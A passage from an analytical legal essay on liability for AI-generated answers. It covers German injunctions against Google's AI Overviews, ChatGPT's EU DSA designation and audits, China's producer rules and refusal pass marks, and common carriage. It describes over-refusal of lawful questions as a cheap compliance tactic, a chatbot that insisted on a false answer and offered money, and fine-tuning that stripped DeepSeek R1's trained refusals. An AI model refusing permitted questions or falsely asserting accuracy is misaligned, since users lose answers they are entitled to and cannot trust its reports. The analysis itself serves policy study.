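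The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which they said would have concluded that the statements were false. That may be true in this case, but it is a poor general test because chatbots often agree with people who contradict them. A fraudster who denied a true report might get the same result. Comparing the answer with the linked articles is safer, and in this case searching them for the doctor's name would have been enough.

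### The state of the appeals

The Munich ruling was not yet final when Connor (2026) covered it in June in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. No decision on Google's planned appeal had emerged by early December 2026, and no appeal had been reported in the Berlin case.

Neither case can go to the Federal Court of Justice on appeal, because both were applications for interim injunctions, and German procedure ends those at the higher regional court. The judges in the Hamm case did allow an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That case rests on unfair competition law, however, so even a clear ruling might not settle when a statement about a person or company becomes the developer's own. Only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret the DSA's exemptions, and no regional court's view binds judges elsewhere in the EU.

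### What the Munich approach rewards

A developer that expects other courts to follow the Munich court has good reason to compare each accusation with its source before showing it. It should check that the source is about the same person or company, since mix-ups over this caused the errors in both the Munich and Aachen cases. It also needs staff who can handle complaints sent to the wrong address, and a way to correct an answer within days.

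Correcting the answer may not prevent an injunction. Google argued that the publishers no longer needed one because the original texts had disappeared. LG München I disagreed, since the model could produce them again and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if that happened. The injunction carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts impose such fines only on a company that is at fault, so a good filter still reduces a developer's risk of being fined.

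A search engine's cheapest response may be to show no overview for risky searches. It loses less this way than a chatbot does by refusing, because users still get the links, which the older precedents still protect. With 5 cents at stake in each answer, the strictly liable developer in the earlier example refused whenever the risk exceeded 1 in 2,000. If a search engine loses only 1 cent by showing links alone, it will drop the overview whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000.

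Because a search engine can easily show links instead, it also has less incentive to check an overview. It would not spend 2 cents checking an overview that is worth only 1 cent more than the links. If the check costs half a cent and is always right, checking is worthwhile for risks between about 1 in 20,000 and 50%, which includes the scam question. Whether Munich's rule produces more accurate overviews or fewer of them therefore depends a good deal on the cost of checking.

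Showing fewer overviews would do less harm than refusals by a standalone assistant, because search users would still have the links. Someone worried about a magazine subscription could still find the law firm's warning, and would probably notice that it concerned another company. But the links also lead to angry reviews and mistaken forum posts, and the reader could have learned from a careful overview which of these were reliable.

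### What the Berlin approach rewards

The Berlin court's reasoning favours an overview that looks like part of the search results. A developer following it would put a link next to each claim, keep the summary close to the pages it describes, and separate it clearly from advertising. The developer would also avoid choosing sources based on who buys advertising, because evidence of doing so could have changed the court's view of who controlled the content.

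Visible links help users as well as the company, but their legal benefit is smaller than it first appears. LG Berlin II thought users would recognise a summary even without express references, so a developer might decide it could omit some. SKW Schwarz considers the links more important, and a cautious company would probably keep them.

A developer could make an overview look less like Google's own statement without making it more accurate, by deleting the opening "yes" and the closing advice and writing "websites report" before each accusation. If no website had reported an accusation, the new wording would only add a false attribution to a false accusation. A court that emphasized claims missing from the sources, as the Munich court did, would still catch this error, but a court that looked mainly at presentation might miss it.

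## Duties placed on ChatGPT as a very large search engine in the EU

The Munich publishers had to sue, and the order they won covers only statements about them. The DSA also contains rules that apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. For the largest services, a regulator supervises the whole system, and a company can break the rules without publishing an unlawful statement, for instance by failing to study what its system does. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed these duties on an AI assistant for the first time by designating ChatGPT a very large online search engine.

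### The designation

The threshold for a very large search engine is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The only services in the category before ChatGPT were Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million users, and Google Search, with 364 million. The companies report these numbers themselves, and OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search feature. Its figure rose from 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025 (Euronews, 2025) to 185.6 million a year later, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

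According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts "including by searching the web". A Commission source had earlier told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. The Commission had not released the full decision when The Next Web published *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, so outside experts could not tell how much of ChatGPT the decision covers.

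OpenAI already had the ordinary duties of a search engine. The stricter duties for very large search engines apply from January 2027, four months after the designation. The Commission will supervise compliance together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which is involved because OpenAI's main European company is in Ireland.

### From risk assessment to audit

Article 34 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires OpenAI to assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. It lists four groups of risks:

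- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence

The assessment must consider how severe and probable each risk is, whether people could manipulate the service, and how the risks differ between countries and languages. OpenAI must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

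It must also repeat the assessment every year, and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the second requirement to be demanding for AI developers because they update their models so often. The DSA doesn't specify when a new model counts as a new function, though a model that answers the same questions differently could easily affect the risks more than a new button would.

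Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, with particular attention to how the measures themselves affect fundamental rights. The company can choose from a list that includes redesigning the service, testing its algorithms, giving users more information and checking their ages.

An outside auditor examines all of this once a year at OpenAI's expense. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot have sold OpenAI other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months. Its opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", OpenAI has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

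Under these rules, a designated company breaks the law if it doesn't look for its model's errors, so it can hardly follow the cautious lawyer's advice not to look too closely at them. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. OpenAI may still worry that private claimants will obtain its test results, but it can no longer avoid that risk by not testing.

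### Testing answers about an election

Suppose a member state is about to elect a parliament, and users ask ChatGPT two million questions about how to vote, three-quarters in the majority language and the rest in a minority language. These numbers are invented.

OpenAI would first need to know how often ChatGPT's answers are wrong. It could write test questions about registration, deadlines and identity documents, ask ChatGPT each one many times because the replies vary, and have local experts check the replies against the official rules. Suppose ChatGPT's answers are wrong 4% of the time in the majority language and 12% in the minority language, and it refuses 1% of questions in both. If minority-language speakers ask a quarter of the questions, they receive half of the wrong answers.

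OpenAI could have ChatGPT check the electoral authority's website before it answers. In this hypothetical, the check cuts the error rates to 1% and 2% but doubles refusals, because ChatGPT sometimes finds no official page. OpenAI could also have ChatGPT refuse every question about voting and link to the authority.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,860,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 |
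| Official website first | 1,935,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Refuse and link | 0 | 0 | 2,000,000 |

Checking the official website prevents 95,000 wrong answers and adds 20,000 refusals. Refusing everything would prevent the remaining 25,000 wrong answers, but users would lose about 77 correct answers for each wrong answer prevented. The link makes up for some of that loss, since a person who wants to know when polling stations close can click on it, but it is much less useful to someone who asks how two parties differ on pensions.

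For political questions like that one, OpenAI would need other measurements. It could measure how often ChatGPT invents a party's policy, and check whether it refuses questions about one party more often than about another. It could also test whether a dishonest campaign could spread a false claim through ChatGPT, by publishing test pages that contain one and seeing whether ChatGPT repeats it.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) cover election risks specifically. According to The Decoder, they recommend that AI-generated content be identifiable and draw on reliable sources. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission publishes guidelines under the DSA* notes that a company that takes other measures must prove to the Commission that they are equally effective. Having ChatGPT consult the official website is therefore legally safer for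 OpenAI, and it also gives voters the most correct answers.

An auditor would check that OpenAI had measured the right things in both languages, that the change had reduced errors, and that the company had considered how refusals could harm voters. It wouldn't need to decide whether ChatGPT had wronged any particular voter. The auditor should also run its own test, with enough questions to check OpenAI's error rate reliably. If 5% of minority-language answers are wrong, an auditor who asks 100 questions has about a 12% chance of finding two errors or fewer, and might accept OpenAI's figure of 2%. With 1,000 questions, the auditor would almost never find an error rate as low as 2%.

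Judging whether 2% is good enough is harder, because the DSA sets no acceptable error rate. The auditor could compare ChatGPT with ordinary search results, with other assistants or with its own performance the year before, and these comparisons might well lead to different opinions.

### Researchers' access to data

The Commission can order OpenAI to explain its algorithms and give access to its databases. Article 40 also opens some data to outside researchers. To see data that is not public, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

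In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) count this access among the main benefits of the designation. They report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

A separate provision gives a wider group of researchers access to whatever is publicly visible on a service. This helps a good deal with social networks, where many posts are public, but less with ChatGPT, where most conversations are private. Researchers can put their own election questions to ChatGPT and count the errors and refusals, but to find out what voters actually asked, they would need conversation logs with personal details removed. Getting those logs may take a while. By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received eight applications for access, and PPC Land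 reports that six were withdrawn.

### Fines and the road to them

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach, or €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The maximum fine for supplying misleading information is 1% of turnover.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. It can also accept binding promises from the company and close the case without a fine. Temu was fined almost exactly two years after its designation. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first fine would come in August 2028. A company found in breach of its risk duties must also submit an action plan that includes another independent audit.

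### Search function or whole chatbot?

ChatGPT decides when to search the web, and it answers many questions without searching. According to The Next Web, which cites a report in Politico, the stricter duties should cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. A voter could ask for the candidates, receive an answer based on a search, and then ask which of them suits her, all within a minute. The second answer is more likely to affect her vote, but ChatGPT could give it from its weights.

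Article 34 applies to a service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's chat function could be a related system of its search function, so that the article would cover both. The Commission's announcement also mentions related systems when it describes its new investigative powers. The argument seems sound at least for the model, which writes the answers whether or not it has searched. Vermeulen and Lemoine also compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. That example could just as well support leaving the chat function out.

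*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), written before the designation, proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. OpenAI would then have to assess the risks of both. Under the DSA, an online platform is a host that also spreads its users' information to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace.

They base the search label on the DSA's definition, which covers services that let users search "in principle, all websites", and on a recital in the EU's AI Act that expressly mentions the possibility of chatbots working as search engines. They would also apply the label to answers written without a search, because the model learned from much of the web and meets the same need for information. This goes too far, because an encyclopedia also answers many of the questions people type into Google, yet nobody can use it to search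 all websites.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a platform mainly because of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users can build with their own instructions and files and then offer to everyone else. OpenAI stores this material for its users and makes it public, as a platform does. Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that OpenAI hosts users' prompts, but they accept that private prompts don't make ChatGPT a platform.

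One objection to labelling ChatGPT a platform is that the label could help OpenAI in court. Platforms normally carry what their users upload, so OpenAI's lawyers would surely argue that the model's output is also third-party content and claim the hosting exemption for it. But Lorente and Gardhouse apply the label only to what users supply, and concede that the model's outputs don't meet the definition of hosting. OpenAI could host a file that a user uploads to a custom GPT and still be responsible for a false sentence the model writes about it. The search engine label carries the same risk, because a search engine is also an intermediary.

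João Pedro Quintais, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks ChatGPT has a third function, closer to publishing its own content. The DSA has no category for this, and Lorente and Gardhouse themselves doubt that a law built around other people's content suits systems that generate their own.

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objects that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She fears that emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design will escape the strictest duties. The Raine family alleges these harms in its American lawsuit. Article 34 does list mental well-being and the protection of minors among the risks to assess, so her objection depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. If it covers only search, OpenAI could leave months of a teenager's conversations out of its assessment because ChatGPT rarely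 searched the web in them.

The Commission has good reason to take the wider view, because it already treats design as a source of risk. In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design on Instagram and Facebook. Its first formal questions to OpenAI should show whether it intends to treat a chatbot's design the same way.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act places duties on model developers, whether or not their models search the web. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission began enforcing this in August 2026. The main concerns about a model's answers are help with nuclear or biological weapons, hacking and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights. The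 Act therefore gives developers a strong reason to block instructions for making a pathogen, but it does little about the dependency that worries Schaldemose.

### Counting refusals as well as errors

A regulator looks at error rates across many answers, so a single false answer, which is enough for a libel suit, matters only as part of the total. But fines can be so large that even a small increase in the error rate is expensive.

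Suppose each additional percentage point of wrong answers to the two million election questions raises the chance of a €500 million fine by one percentage point. Those 20,000 wrong answers would cost OpenAI €5 million on average, or €250 each. If OpenAI has 5 cents at stake in each answer, as in the earlier examples, it should refuse any question with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of a wrong answer. It would be more cautious than the strictly liable developer, whose threshold was 1 in 2,000.

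If the Commission also objected to refusals, but only a fifth as strongly, each refusal would cost OpenAI €50 and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 5. The assistant would then answer nearly everything, and OpenAI would have good reason to make it more accurate, because that is the only way to reduce errors without refusing more.

The DSA gives the Commission grounds to take refusals into account, because Article 34 lists freedom of expression and information among its rights and Article 35 requires companies to consider how their safety measures affect it. An EU report on systemic risks, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, warns that over-moderation by technology companies may harm civic discourse and freedom of expression.

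It is uncertain whether the Commission will act on this. PPC Land's list of DSA fines includes none for removing or refusing too much. Newspapers will report that a chatbot gave voters the wrong date, but few will notice that it declined to explain a party's tax policy. Until auditors and researchers routinely publish refusal rates, a refusal will probably cost OpenAI much less than €50.

### Vague risks and cautious companies

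Critics fear that companies facing vague duties and heavy fines will restrict more than they need to. The duties are vague. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the listed topics "broad and ambiguous". *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* also finds the definitions vague but argues that the cycle of assessments can still work. When the Commission consulted on its election guidelines, academics asked it in *Response Consultation Art 35 Guidelines* (2024) to define its core concepts and explain when a measure is proportionate.

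The board of national regulators that advises the Commission is supposed to report each year on the main risks and the best ways to reduce them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the board's first report for covering only harms that had already happened and for not examining how common they were across services or countries. OpenAI could not use such a report to work out what error rate the Commission would accept.

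A company that doesn't know the standard may choose whatever is easiest to defend. If ChatGPT refuses all questions about voting, OpenAI can show its auditor an error rate of zero, while the value of the answers users lost is harder to measure. But the Commission must give a company its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine, and a company that has recorded its reasons for answering can use that time to defend them or correct its system. This should make a developer less nervous about single answers than it would be under strict liability. The risk of over-refusal is greater for whole subjects, such as elections, where a company may decide that answering isn't worth an argument with the regulator.

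Supervising error rates also does little for any individual victim. OpenAI could halve the rate of false accusations against small companies, from 1 in 500 answers to 1 in 1,000, and receive a positive audit. But if ChatGPT kept calling the magazine publisher a scam, the publisher would still have to sue.

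## China's rule that the provider answers as producer of the output

The DSA requires OpenAI to study ChatGPT's errors, but it sets no acceptable error rate and leaves open whether an answer is OpenAI's own statement. In China, by contrast, a 2023 regulation makes the company offering a generative AI service responsible as the producer of the service's output, and a 2025 national standard sets pass marks for answers and refusals.

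### What Article 9 requires

Seven regulators led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 9, providers "shall assume responsibility as a producer of online information content", as translated in the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

Article 9 treats AI providers as "producers" in the sense of those who create online content, not manufacturers. Chinese internet rules already distinguished such producers from platforms that carry content. A provider is anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface, so the rule can apply to both the developer of a model and a deployer. Research and in-house systems that the public can't use are exempt.

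Article 4 sets out the content duties. It prohibits inciting subversion, harming the nation's image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, along with "fake and harmful information". Providers must also respect other people's reputation, privacy and intellectual property. The general duty on accuracy is weaker, since providers only have to take "effective measures" to increase it.

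Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. The article is unusually specific in requiring retraining, since most liability rules let the company choose between a refusal, a filter and a new alignment target.

The final text dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) that was in the April 2023 draft. Regulators can still impose penalties under other laws, and in serious cases they can order a company to suspend the service, which would cost a large provider far more than the fine.

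Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A general-purpose chatbot easily fits that description, and in practice its provider has to register and satisfy a regulator before releasing it to the public. Google, by contrast, could launch AI Overviews in Germany and argue about them in court afterwards.

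### Pass marks for answers and refusals

The tests come from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025). The standard took effect in November 2025 and was developed from TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. The "T" marks it as recommended, and the figures below come from an appendix of reference methods. But the standard is partly meant to support registration, so providers have good reason to meet those figures. Its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that regulators can enforce the more stringent measures in such a competitive industry.

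The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are mostly political, such as subversion and harm to the national image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and bad answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

| Test | Smallest bank allowed | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to refuse | 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
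| Questions to answer | 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Content of answers | 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |

The banks need updating every month. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so whoever compiles the list has a lot of discretion over the rest.

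Suppose each refusal bank has 500 questions and an evaluator asks all of them. To pass, the model must refuse at least 475 questions in the first bank and no more than 25 in the second. If the evaluator draws only 300 from each bank, the limits are 285 and 15, and the test is less reliable. A model that would answer 30 of the 500 questions in the first bank fails the full test but has about a one in six chance of passing the smaller one.

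The cap on refusals rules out the easiest way to comply, which would be to refuse anything that mentions China. The second bank must contain at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A model that declined all of them would far exceed the cap.

But the cap allows 25 refusals, and a subject may have only 20 questions, so a model could refuse every question about Chinese history and still pass. The cap also sets no standard for the quality of answers, so a model could probably meet it by reciting an official position or changing the subject. And it doesn't limit refusals of questions in the first bank, which could include a factual question about a real event if its compilers think an answer would harm the national image.

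For the 90% mark, the standard defines the model's output as the raw text, before any other processing. An output filter therefore can't help a model reach that mark. The provider has to build the political limits into the model itself, and can then add filters as a second layer.

The question about whether a magazine publisher is a scam is treated quite differently. Defamation is one of the 31 risks, but it isn't among the 17 that must be covered in the bank of questions to refuse. Under the standard, providers should refuse only obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and answer everything else, so the assistant should answer this one. Its answer shouldn't be defamatory, but only 20 of the 2,000 content questions have to concern damage to someone's reputation, and a model can pass with up to 200 bad answers. It could therefore libel someone in all 20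 and still pass. The pass marks are mainly a tool of political control and put little pressure on providers to avoid ordinary libel.

### The invented campus and the invented prison sentence

Article 9 might suggest that a provider is liable for every false answer. Chinese courts have not read it that way.

In June 2025 a man used a chatbot to look up a university for a relative who was applying, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it replied that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it replied that it had made a mistake and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan, according to the newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026).

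The court dismissed his claim. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove that the company was at fault and he had suffered harm. The false answer hadn't affected any of his later decisions. The court thought strict liability unsuitable because chatbot answers are not generally dangerous, developers have limited control over them, and strict liability could hold back innovation. It also held that the chatbot could not make a promise for itself or the company. Air Canada lost on a similar point, but its customer had relied on what the chatbot told him.

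The Hangzhou court used the Interim Measures to decide how much care the company owed. It distinguished prohibited content, which a provider must review strictly, from ordinary mistakes, for which the law sets no such duty. *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, Liang's note for the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the courts' direction as strict on illegal content and pragmatic on accuracy. This approach closely follows the text of Article 4.

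Baidu fared worse in a Nanjing case. In September 2024, a lawyer named Li Xiaoliang searched for himself and found an AI answer stating that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of him in his robes. 中财网's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), a reprint from the Workers' Daily, adds that the supposed crime was causing an explosion. Li sent a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly, but the accusation never fully disappeared. Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable and that it was a neutral technology provider.

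Courts at two levels found Baidu at fault. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court called the provider a content producer and publisher, with a higher duty to review information it had actively processed and displayed. But Li got only an apology, because the judges refused his claim for money. They reasoned that the technology was young and Baidu had taken steps to fix the problem, according to the Legal Daily (法治日报) report *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026).

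The two results are compatible because the Hangzhou claimant was a user who had noticed the mistake himself and suffered no loss from it, while Li was a bystander whose complaints had not solved the problem.

### Infringing images, and users who publish

Courts have been more willing to hold providers liable for images. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform that produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, for users who typed his name. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, compare this judgment with later ones from Zhejiang and Shanghai.

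In the Zhejiang case, users of a Hangzhou platform had created and shared small models that drew Ultraman. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the platform had not made or distributed the pictures itself, but the court held it liable for contributing to the infringement because it had not taken reasonable care. An appeal court agreed. A law firm's survey, *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026), describes a similar approach, in which a court considers how involved the provider was and how much control it had over prompts and results. Ultraman is also easy to filter, since a platform can recognise his name much more reliably than a false statement about a lawyer.

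Courts also place responsibility on people who publish what an assistant writes for them. 北京互联网法院's *AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026) describes a case in which a man asked an AI to write a video script about a livestreamer who had died. The script claimed that the streamer's team had pressed him to keep working against his doctor's advice. The Beijing Internet Court held the man liable to the streamer's agency because he had posted the script without checking it. This kind of liability helps when a user spreads a falsehood, but it would not have helped Li, because the accusation against Li came straight from Baidu.

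### A producer with a host's protection

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the opinion guides courts in applying existing law and creates no new law, but carries considerable practical authority. The opinion makes ordinary fault the default standard for harm involving AI, unless a statute provides otherwise.

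For reputation, privacy and similar rights, the opinion adopts notice-based liability. A provider is liable if someone tells it that its AI has produced infringing content and it does not act promptly. A senior official of the court told the state broadcaster 央视新闻, in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), that providers cannot foresee everything users will type and that the law cannot require them to review every output in advance. Users who deliberately induce infringing output are also liable. The opinion's example measures include stopping the content and blocking the prompts that lead to it. A developer can do both quickly with a filter, so a crude block on a person's name is an obvious response.

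Copyright claims depend more directly on control. 刘 (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that courts should consider who supplied the training data, what precautions each party took and who profited. A developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and how its model works, because nobody else has that evidence.

Fault liability can be reconciled with Article 9, which makes providers responsible as producers "in accordance with the law", because under Chinese civil law even a human author is normally liable for defamation only if at fault. The notice rule is harder to reconcile, because it comes from a Civil Code article about content that users post. The country's highest court thus gives the provider the protection of a host, even though regulators call it a producer.

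*技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), published in the court's newspaper, 人民法院报, defends the borrowing on the grounds that harm from generated content closely resembles ordinary online infringement. That is true when a user tricks the model into writing a libel, but not when the model invents a prison sentence, because the victim then has no other author to sue. The newspaper adds that courts may still hold a provider liable without notice if the infringement was obvious, although the opinion has no separate article on this. Li would probably still win under the opinion because he complained, but someone who lost a job over an answer that nobody had reported would have a much weaker claim.

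So a Chinese provider faces strict supervision of some subjects and fairly mild civil liability for the rest. With the invented figures used earlier, notice-based liability let the developer answer any question with less than a 1 in 20 chance of producing a libel, until someone complained. If a politically forbidden answer has a one in a million chance of causing a suspension that costs $500 million, each such answer costs $500 on average. A developer with 5 cents at stake would then refuse any question with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a forbidden answer. The same assistant would discuss the magazine publisher freely but avoid many political questions.

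### What researchers have measured

Refusal rates fit this pattern, at least on political questions. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked several models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so the gap may have changed.

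A refusal can come from training or from a filter, and DeepSeek has used both. In January 2025 people using its website saw answers on sensitive subjects appear and then vanish, which is how an output filter behaves. In *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues (2025) collected politically sensitive prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model itself refused and other models answered. Anyone can download R1 and run it without the company's website, so those refusals must come from the weights. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further on about 40,000 prompts, which removed many of the refusals.

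A deployer outside China that downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filter, even though no law there requires the refusals. It can remove them with further training, as Perplexity did, but only if it knows about them.

These studies provide little evidence about producer liability in general because they test models on political topics, where Chinese companies were following censorship rules long before Article 9. To detect an effect of ordinary liability, a researcher would need to ask Chinese and foreign models about the honesty of small companies or the records of local lawyers, ideally before and after the September 2026 opinion.

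### Producer liability under other constitutions

An American legislature could not copy this system. A law that required chatbots to refuse questions harmful to the nation's image would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, and a law that required them to pass a test of political refusals before release would be no easier to defend. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would be a serious obstacle to a similar rule in Europe.

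Making a developer answer for its output need not lead to political silence. The Munich court, for example, gave Google a duty to check a law firm's article. The silence in China comes from a broad list of forbidden subjects and a regulator that can keep a service off the market. In the Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, 程 (2026) warns that piling on duties indiscriminately often makes systems more conservative instead of safer. The warning is about civil liability but applies at least as well to registration.

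The second question bank is worth borrowing. European auditors have no agreed limit on how often an assistant may refuse lawful questions, and a test with a cap would reveal such refusals. The test would need a separate limit for each subject, so that a model couldn't pass while refusing every question about one of them. The first bank could include only requests that are already unlawful to fulfil. Regulators should publish sample questions from both banks so that people can object if a legitimate question is in the wrong one.

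## Common carriage and a duty to answer without discrimination

China's cap on refusals requires providers to answer most ordinary questions. An older American rule requires common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, to accept all customers on reasonable terms. In return, they are largely free of liability for what they carry. Some American politicians and scholars want to extend this arrangement to internet companies, and the federal government has started to require political neutrality, a related condition, in its contracts for AI models.

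### The carrier's bargain

*Bargaining for Free Speech* (Candeub, 2020) describes common carriage as a deal between the government and a powerful company. The company gives up its right to discriminate by sender or content, and in return receives privileges such as a protected market, the use of public land or relief from lawsuits. Candeub was co-counsel in suits against Twitter over a duty not to discriminate, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his historical account shows how much the terms of these deals have varied.

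The earliest carriers had more liability than other businesses. Innkeepers and ferrymen had to pay for customers' lost goods even without proof of fault, because a traveller often had no other inn or ferry to choose. American courts relaxed this rule in the nineteenth century. Companies that carried messages gained broad protection from defamation claims, although a telegraph company could still be liable for a telegram that was defamatory on its face. That exception makes some sense, because a telegraph clerk had to read the words to send them.

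Telegraph companies also made mistakes of their own, which are the closest thing in carriage law to a hallucination. A company could limit its liability for garbling a message, but it had to offer customers an insured, "repeated" message at a higher price. In 1921 Justice Louis Brandeis called such a limit "an inherent part of the rate". An AI developer could do the same by selling cheap answers without a guarantee and more expensive ones that it had checked and guaranteed. This might work for a customer who relies on the answer, but it wouldn't help the magazine publisher, who bought neither kind and never agreed to a limit.

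Carriers may discriminate if they have a good reason. Railways could charge large shippers less, and the American rules on network neutrality, which for a time stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic, made an exception for "reasonable network management". Candeub would forbid only discrimination without a valid business or technical reason. Volokh (2021), in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?*, gives examples of what courts and prosecutors have required of carriers. A telephone company could not cut off customers merely on suspicion of using the line for gambling. But carriers sometimes have to watch for illegal shipments, and in 2013 UPS agreed to forfeit $40 million it had received from illicit online pharmacies.

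### Who counts as a carrier

Lawyers have argued for more than a century about which businesses owe this duty. Bruce Wyman, writing in the early 1900s, thought it applied to businesses with monopoly power. His contemporary Charles Burdick thought it applied to any business that held itself out as open to the public. The Supreme Court had already suggested a third test in *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), which allowed Illinois to regulate grain warehouses because they were "affected with a public interest". Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the same could be said of almost any business, including one that sold calico gowns.

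In *What's in a Name?*, Yoo (2024) accepts only Burdick's test. Monopoly power fails as a test because Standard Oil had it without being a carrier, while inns in large cities had to take all comers despite having many competitors. The Supreme Court abandoned the public-interest test in 1934, when it recognised that the phrase does not identify any particular kind of business.

If the duty depends on holding out, a company could escape it by announcing that it doesn't serve everyone, as Bhagwat (2022) concedes in *Why Social Media Platforms Are Not Common Carriers*. Volokh points out that railways had to carry passengers of all races regardless of what they announced. He prefers to ask whether a business routinely makes individual decisions about whom to serve.

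Bhagwat adds that communications carriers must be indifferent to content. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, said in 1966 that the customer alone chooses what a carrier transmits. The federal statute similarly defines telecommunications as sending "information of the user's choosing" between points the user picks, "without change in the form or content".

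An AI assistant fits some of these tests better than others. Almost anyone can open a ChatGPT account, so OpenAI holds the service out to the public, but it also publishes a long list of things the model will not do. The public-interest test would easily cover an assistant, but it is broad enough to cover nearly everything. Market power is harder to show while several companies sell assistants of similar quality. The statutory definition excludes the answers because the user chooses the question and the model writes the reply.

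### The case for treating platforms as carriers

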